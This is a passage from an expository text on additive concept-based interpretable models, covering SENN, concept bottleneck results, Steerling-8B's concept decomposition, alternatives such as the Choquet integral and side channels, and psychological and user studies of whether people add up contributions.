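The experiments show that a model that simply adds up concept contributions can be accurate on small tasks. On handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), SENN's best accuracy was 99.11%, slightly better than is typical for LeNet, the small network that this SENN resembles. On small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), SENN reached 78.56%, about the same as other models of its size at the time. Both results are now mainly of historical interest.

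On the recidivism data (COMPAS), SENN reached 82.02% accuracy and logistic regression 78.54%. Logistic regression also adds up its contributions, on the log-odds scale, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adding contributions. Unlike logistic regression, SENN lets the relevance of each column vary with the input, which allows curves and interactions. The gap may also be partly due to chance, since the paper gives one figure per model with no margin of error. On this data set and one about breast cancer, the stability penalty often raised accuracy, even though it pushes the relevances towards constants. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the penalty reduced overfitting.

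A sum with unrestricted relevances loses no accuracy in principle, because the relevances can capture almost any interaction between concepts. Accuracy drops when the relevances are constant, as in a concept bottleneck model with a linear last layer.

### When constant weights are enough

Suppose wheels and headlights each appear in half of all photographs, independently of each other, and the correct output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The additive function with the smallest squared error is

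h_1/2 + h_2/2 − 1/4

The best additive fit gives 0.75 when both concepts are present, 0.25 when one is, and −0.25 when neither is. These values explain only two thirds of the variance in the correct output, but a cut-off at 0.5 classifies every photograph correctly as "both" or "not both". An additive function does much worse on exclusive-or, where the best fit is a constant 0.5 and no cut-off on any additive score classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly. An additive model can therefore miss some interactions and still choose the right class.

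Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared a linear last layer with a small two-layer network. Their models recognise 112 concepts, such as a grey back, in photographs of birds and use them to choose among 200 species. They made a given share of the training labels wrong to imitate careless annotation. They repeated the comparison with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that favours solutions whose error stays low when the network's weights change slightly. The table gives the percentage of birds classified correctly.

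| Wrong labels | Linear | Two layers | Linear, with SAM | Two layers, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| 20% | 50.3 | 47.4 | 54.2 | 51.6 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

The linear layer did better than the two-layer network every time, although some of the gaps were no larger than the variation between training runs. Park and colleagues suspect that the two-layer network overfits to noisy concepts. They call the comparison preliminary because it covers only one nonlinear design.

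Another of their results explains why the nonlinear layer had so little to gain. When they replaced every estimated concept with its true value, the linear model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy. A better aggregation could then have removed at most 0.2 points of error, so almost all the mistakes at 74.3% came from misrecognised concepts. But the task is easy for a linear layer, because the standard version of this data set gives all birds of a species the same concept labels. The layer only has to tell 200 fixed lists of labels apart.

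Accuracy can also be misleading about what a linear layer is adding up. With 40% wrong labels, training the concept detector and the last layer together kept species accuracy at 50.1%, compared with 4.0% when they were trained separately. But concept accuracy fell to 57.3%, barely better than a coin toss, compared with 85.4% under separate training. The jointly trained model must have been getting species information through leakage.

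*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* describes a task on which linear layers fail even though the concepts contain all the necessary information. The task is to predict the sum of two handwritten digits. Models with a linear last layer were accurate with an extra channel of uninterpretable numbers but very inaccurate without it. Models with a neural network on top of the concepts did well without the extra channel.

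It seems odd that a sum cannot learn addition, and the reason lies in the form of the question. Suppose the model has to say whether two digits add up to 10. The answer is yes for (3, 7) and (4, 6) and no for (3, 6) and (4, 7). Any additive score has the same total over the first two pairs as over the last two, so no cut-off can separate them. Now let the 19 possible answers compete, with the highest score winning, and give answer y the score

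2y(d_1 + d_2) − y²

where d_1 and d_2 are the digits. This is additive in the digits, and it is highest when y equals their sum. The paper obtains predictions by applying a threshold to the model's output, which suggests that its models were answering yes-or-no questions. With competing answers, the linear layer might have done much better.

### Steerling-8B

Additive aggregation is also possible in a large language model. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). All the figures that follow come from its developers' own paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

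A language model gives each possible token a logit. Just before this step, Steerling divides its internal state h, a long list of numbers, into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors that stand for known concepts. There are more than 33,000 of these, with names and descriptions. The second part, û, does the same for about three times as many unknown concepts, which the model learned without names. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the last layer is linear, the logit of token y is an exact sum:

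ℓ_y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

where W_y is the last layer's weight vector for that token. A known concept with activation k_i and vector K_i contributes k_i K_iᵀW_y. In SENN's terms, K_iᵀW_y is the relevance. It depends on the token but is the same for every text, so Steerling's last step resembles a concept bottleneck model more than a SENN.

Madsen and colleagues set out five conditions for an interpretable model, and the one they call agreement is the closest to the requirements on g. It says that the contributions must predict the effect of an intervention before anyone runs the model again:

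|actual change in ℓ_y − predicted change in ℓ_y| ≤ ξ

for some tolerance ξ. With an additive last step, they argue, the tolerance can be zero, because deleting a concept lowers the logit by exactly its contribution.

This holds only if the residual stays fixed. The model computes the residual ε as h − k̂ − û, so if it recomputed ε after someone deleted a concept, ε would absorb the deleted part and the logit would not change. Any model with a linear last layer can get an exact sum by splitting its internal state into arbitrary vectors plus a remainder, so exactness alone does not make the split informative. Steerling's split is informative because training sometimes deletes the residual and sometimes substitutes annotated concepts for estimated ones, which teaches the model to put information into the concepts.

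The developers add up the absolute sizes of the three terms (known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual) and measure success by the share that comes from concepts. For Steerling this share is 87.6%, which leaves about 12% for the residual. But this counts the unknown concepts too, and using absolute sizes can hide cancellation. If the known concepts contribute 5, the unknown concepts −4 and the residual 1, the concepts' share is 90%, but the logit is only 2 and half of it comes from the residual.

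Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual, which would have raised the share to 100%, but they kept it because the model lost too much capability without it. This is probably the most direct evidence in their report that forcing everything through concepts makes a model less capable, even when most of those concepts have no names.

They nevertheless argue that interpretability reduces accuracy only slightly at scale. They trained small models with and without the concept layer, across three orders of magnitude of computation, and fitted curves to the prediction error. They conclude that the concept layer causes a "small, fixed" offset in how the models scale. In the fits, error scaled as computation to the power −0.060 for ordinary next-token models and −0.070 for those with concepts. For diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens and include Steerling, the exponents were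 −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them.

Madsen and colleagues do not believe that models with concepts improve faster, even though these exponents literally imply it. They point out that the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4% in Steerling, so the smallest models start with a handicap that disappears as they grow. The fits predicted Steerling's error fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72, which supports the claim that the concept layer does not reduce accuracy more in larger models. A better test would be to compare Steerling with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer.

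On standard benchmarks, Steerling's average score is within about 10% of that of other open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These models also differ from Steerling in their data and design, so the gap cannot be attributed to the concept layer alone.

The sign of a concept's contribution matters when suppressing that concept. Steerling's developers tried to stop the model from writing about academic and commercial publishing by subtracting that concept's contribution from every logit. This made publishing words less likely, but it also made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the concept's contributions to them had been negative. The developers now subtract only the positive contributions.

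### What the alternatives give up

The mildest relaxation is to add terms for pairs of concepts:

g(z_1, …, z_k) = c + φ_1(z_1) + … + φ_k(z_k) + φ_12(z_1, z_2) + …

Adding pair terms gives up non-interaction, but only for the listed pairs, and each term can be drawn as a heat map. It also gives up permutation invariance unless every pair has the same function. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues compared additive models with and without pair terms on predicting death from pneumonia and readmission to hospital. The models with pair terms ranked patients by risk slightly better, gaining less than 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models without them already did better than logistic regression.

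The same work includes a well-known example of how additivity helps. The pneumonia model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals gave asthma patients more intensive care, but using it to decide who needed care would have been dangerous. Since asthma had its own term, doctors could see the problem and correct that term without changing the rest of the model.

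A mixture of linear models keeps each sum simple and uses the input to select which sum applies. For the lamp with two switches, one model could output h_1 when the second switch is down, and another could output 1 − h_1 when it is up. With both switches up, the explanation shows a starting value of 1 and a contribution of −1 from the first switch. A reader can correctly conclude that moving the first switch down would turn the lamp on. But the explanation omits the second switch, which determined which model applied. A mixture can therefore satisfy all the requirements on g while hiding the interaction in the choice of model.

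Concept embeddings give up more. In a concept embedding model, each concept has two vectors, one for presence and one for absence. The model mixes them according to the concept's activation c_i,

c_i z_{i,1} + (1 − c_i) z_{i,2}

and passes the mixtures for all concepts to a neural network. It computes both vectors from the input, so they can carry much more than the concept's presence. None of the three requirements applies in a useful way, because a concept no longer has a single number as its contribution and the network can combine the vectors however it likes. Park and colleagues also trained such a model on the birds. It became worse at naming the species as the share of wrong labels grew, and with 40% wrong labels only 60.0% of its concept predictions were right, compared with 94.7% for clean labels. The extra information in the vectors did not keep the concepts themselves reliable.

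The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, allows interactions and guarantees that the output never falls when a contribution rises. It assigns a weight v(A) to every group A of concepts. The empty group has weight 0, and adding a concept to a group never lowers its weight. For two non-negative contributions, the formula is

g(z_1, z_2) = v_1z_1 + v_2z_2 + (v_12 − v_1 − v_2) min(z_1, z_2)

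where v_12 is the weight of both concepts together. Let wheels contribute 1.8 and headlights 0.6, with weights of 0.5 for wheels, 0.3 for headlights and 1 for the pair. The output is 0.9 + 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Removing headlights lowers it by 0.3, although headlights alone would produce only 0.18. The extra 0.12 is the interaction.

The Choquet integral is permutation invariant only if each group's weight depends only on the number of concepts in it. The maximum is one such case, with a weight of 1 for every non-empty group. It is monotone but can still ignore a positive contribution, so strict sign preservation needs weights that always increase when a concept joins a group. The general Choquet integral also needs a weight for each group, and 20 concepts form about a million groups. Designers therefore often allow interactions only between pairs, which leaves 20 weights for single concepts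 and 190 for pairs.

Side channels, which carry information from the input to the prediction without going through the concepts, relax P4, the condition that each argument have a meaning. In the simplest design, the model adds one uninterpretable number to the sum of concept contributions. This function is still additive, symmetric and increasing, so it meets every requirement on g, but it violates P4. In the worst case, the extra number alone determines the prediction and the concepts have no effect.

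*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* measures how much a model relies on its side channel by replacing the channel's content with something that does not depend on the input and recording how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even on tasks where they did not need them. A training penalty reduced this reliance. When predicting whether a celebrity in a photograph counts as young, a linear model reached 84.94% accuracy without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Without the penalty, many of the model's largest weights were on uninterpretable numbers. The penalty shifted the large weights to concepts such as grey hair, which seems well worth the loss of 0.2 points of accuracy.

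The paper also counts weights that a model computes for each input as part of the side channel. SENN's relevances are such weights. Replacing them with values that did not depend on the input would turn SENN into a linear model, and any loss of accuracy would show how much the relevances had contributed beyond the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not run this test, but their comparison with logistic regression comes close, because the concepts in that comparison were the raw columns.

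### Do people add?

The argument for a plain sum rests on the assumption that people who see a list of contributions will add them up. Psychological studies of how people combine evidence only partly support this assumption.

Norman Anderson, who developed information integration theory, asked people in the 1960s how much they would like someone described by a few adjectives. In one experiment he compared two very favourable adjectives with the same two plus two mildly favourable ones. If people added, the longer description should have received the higher rating. It received a slightly lower one, which suggests averaging. However, four very favourable adjectives got a higher rating than two, and a simple average does not predict that. Anderson's solution was to include an initial impression in the average:

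R = (w_0s_0 + w_1s_1 + … + w_ns_n) / (w_0 + w_1 + … + w_n)

Here s_i and w_i are the value and weight of adjective i, and s_0 and w_0 are the value and weight of a person's initial impression. Suppose all weights are 1, the initial impression has value 0, very favourable adjectives have value 3 and mildly favourable ones have value 1. Two very favourable adjectives give 6/3 = 2. Adding two mildly favourable ones lowers the result to 8/5 = 1.6, while adding two more very favourable ones raises it to 12/5 = 2.4, so the formula reproduces both findings.

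Under this averaging rule, a new piece of positive evidence lowers the judgement whenever it is weaker than the judgement so far. A reader who averages may find a contribution of 1.8 from wheels more convincing alone than together with 0.6 from headlights, although the model's score is higher in the second case. Listing an irrelevant concept can also change the reader's judgement. Printing the total next to the contributions would help, since the reader would not have to combine them.

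People sometimes multiply instead of averaging. In experiments on gambling, Anderson and James Shanteau found that judgements of a simple bet fitted a multiplying rule, with the chance of winning scaling the value of the prize. This makes sense, because a prize is worth nothing if there is no chance of winning it. The finding is mildly encouraging for SENN, since readers of its explanations have to multiply each activation by a relevance before adding. But judging that a likely prize is worth more than an unlikely one is much easier than doing a calculation like 0.2 times 3 for each of 20 concepts.

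In multiple-cue judgement studies, participants learn to predict a quantity from several cues, such as how poisonous an invented insect is from its colour and shape. Peter Juslin, Linnea Karlsson and Henrik Olsson reported in 2008 that when the cues added up, participants tended to work out the effect of each cue and combine the effects. When the cues did not add up, participants relied more on memories of similar examples. This is the best psychological argument for additive aggregation, since it suggests that people can form an explicit rule for a sum more easily than for an interaction. But the finding may not apply to people reading an explanation, because they are given the contributions, while the participants had to learn from examples.

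Linear formulas also often predict experts' judgements well, but this is only weak evidence that experts combine cues by adding them, because a linear formula can approximate many rules in which more of each cue means more of the outcome, including rules with interactions.

### Can people use additive explanations?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola claim that SENN's explanations are intelligible, but they based this on their own impression of examples and did not test the explanations with participants.

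Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published a more demanding test in 2021, with several thousand participants. People saw the features of New York apartments and the prices predicted by a linear model, a plain weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants also saw the model's coefficients. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting the model's output. But seeing the coefficients did not make people noticeably better at deciding when to follow the model, and it made them worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much to look at.

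Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested in 2020 whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. LIME helped with tabular data, but they found no clear benefit for text. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. Also in 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often trusted and misused plots from additive models and from SHAP, and that few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Asking users whether they like a list of contributions is evidently a poor way to test whether they understand it.

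To understand a concept-based model, people also need concept names that fit. Madsen and colleagues tested the names in part of Steerling's concept library. Eight people saw lists of words typical of 34 concepts and rated possible names for each from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The library's own names, written by a language model, averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for deliberately wrong but similar names. In an earlier phase, however, participants found 17% of the word lists incoherent and another 27% borderline, and even a correct sum of such concepts would be of little use to a reader.

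Most tests of whether users can correct a model use simulated users. Park and colleagues replaced some of the estimated bird concepts with their true values. Correcting ten concepts at random raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8%, while correcting the ten most uncertain ones raised it to 87.0%. Choosing concepts by uncertainty also worked better than choosing those with the largest contributions. A concept with a large contribution matters to the prediction, but the model may well have estimated it correctly, so a list of concepts meant to help users find mistakes should also show uncertainty.

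No study seems to have compared aggregation functions directly. The user studies of linear models vary the number of features or the visibility of the coefficients, and the comparisons of explanation methods change many things at once. A direct test would show every participant the same concepts and contributions but tell each group that the model combines them with a different function, such as the sum, the mean, the maximum or a sum with one pair term. Participants would then predict the output without one of the concepts. One group should be told nothing about g, because people who read a SENN explanation are not told either. If Anderson's results carry over, some people in that group will answer as if the model took an average.
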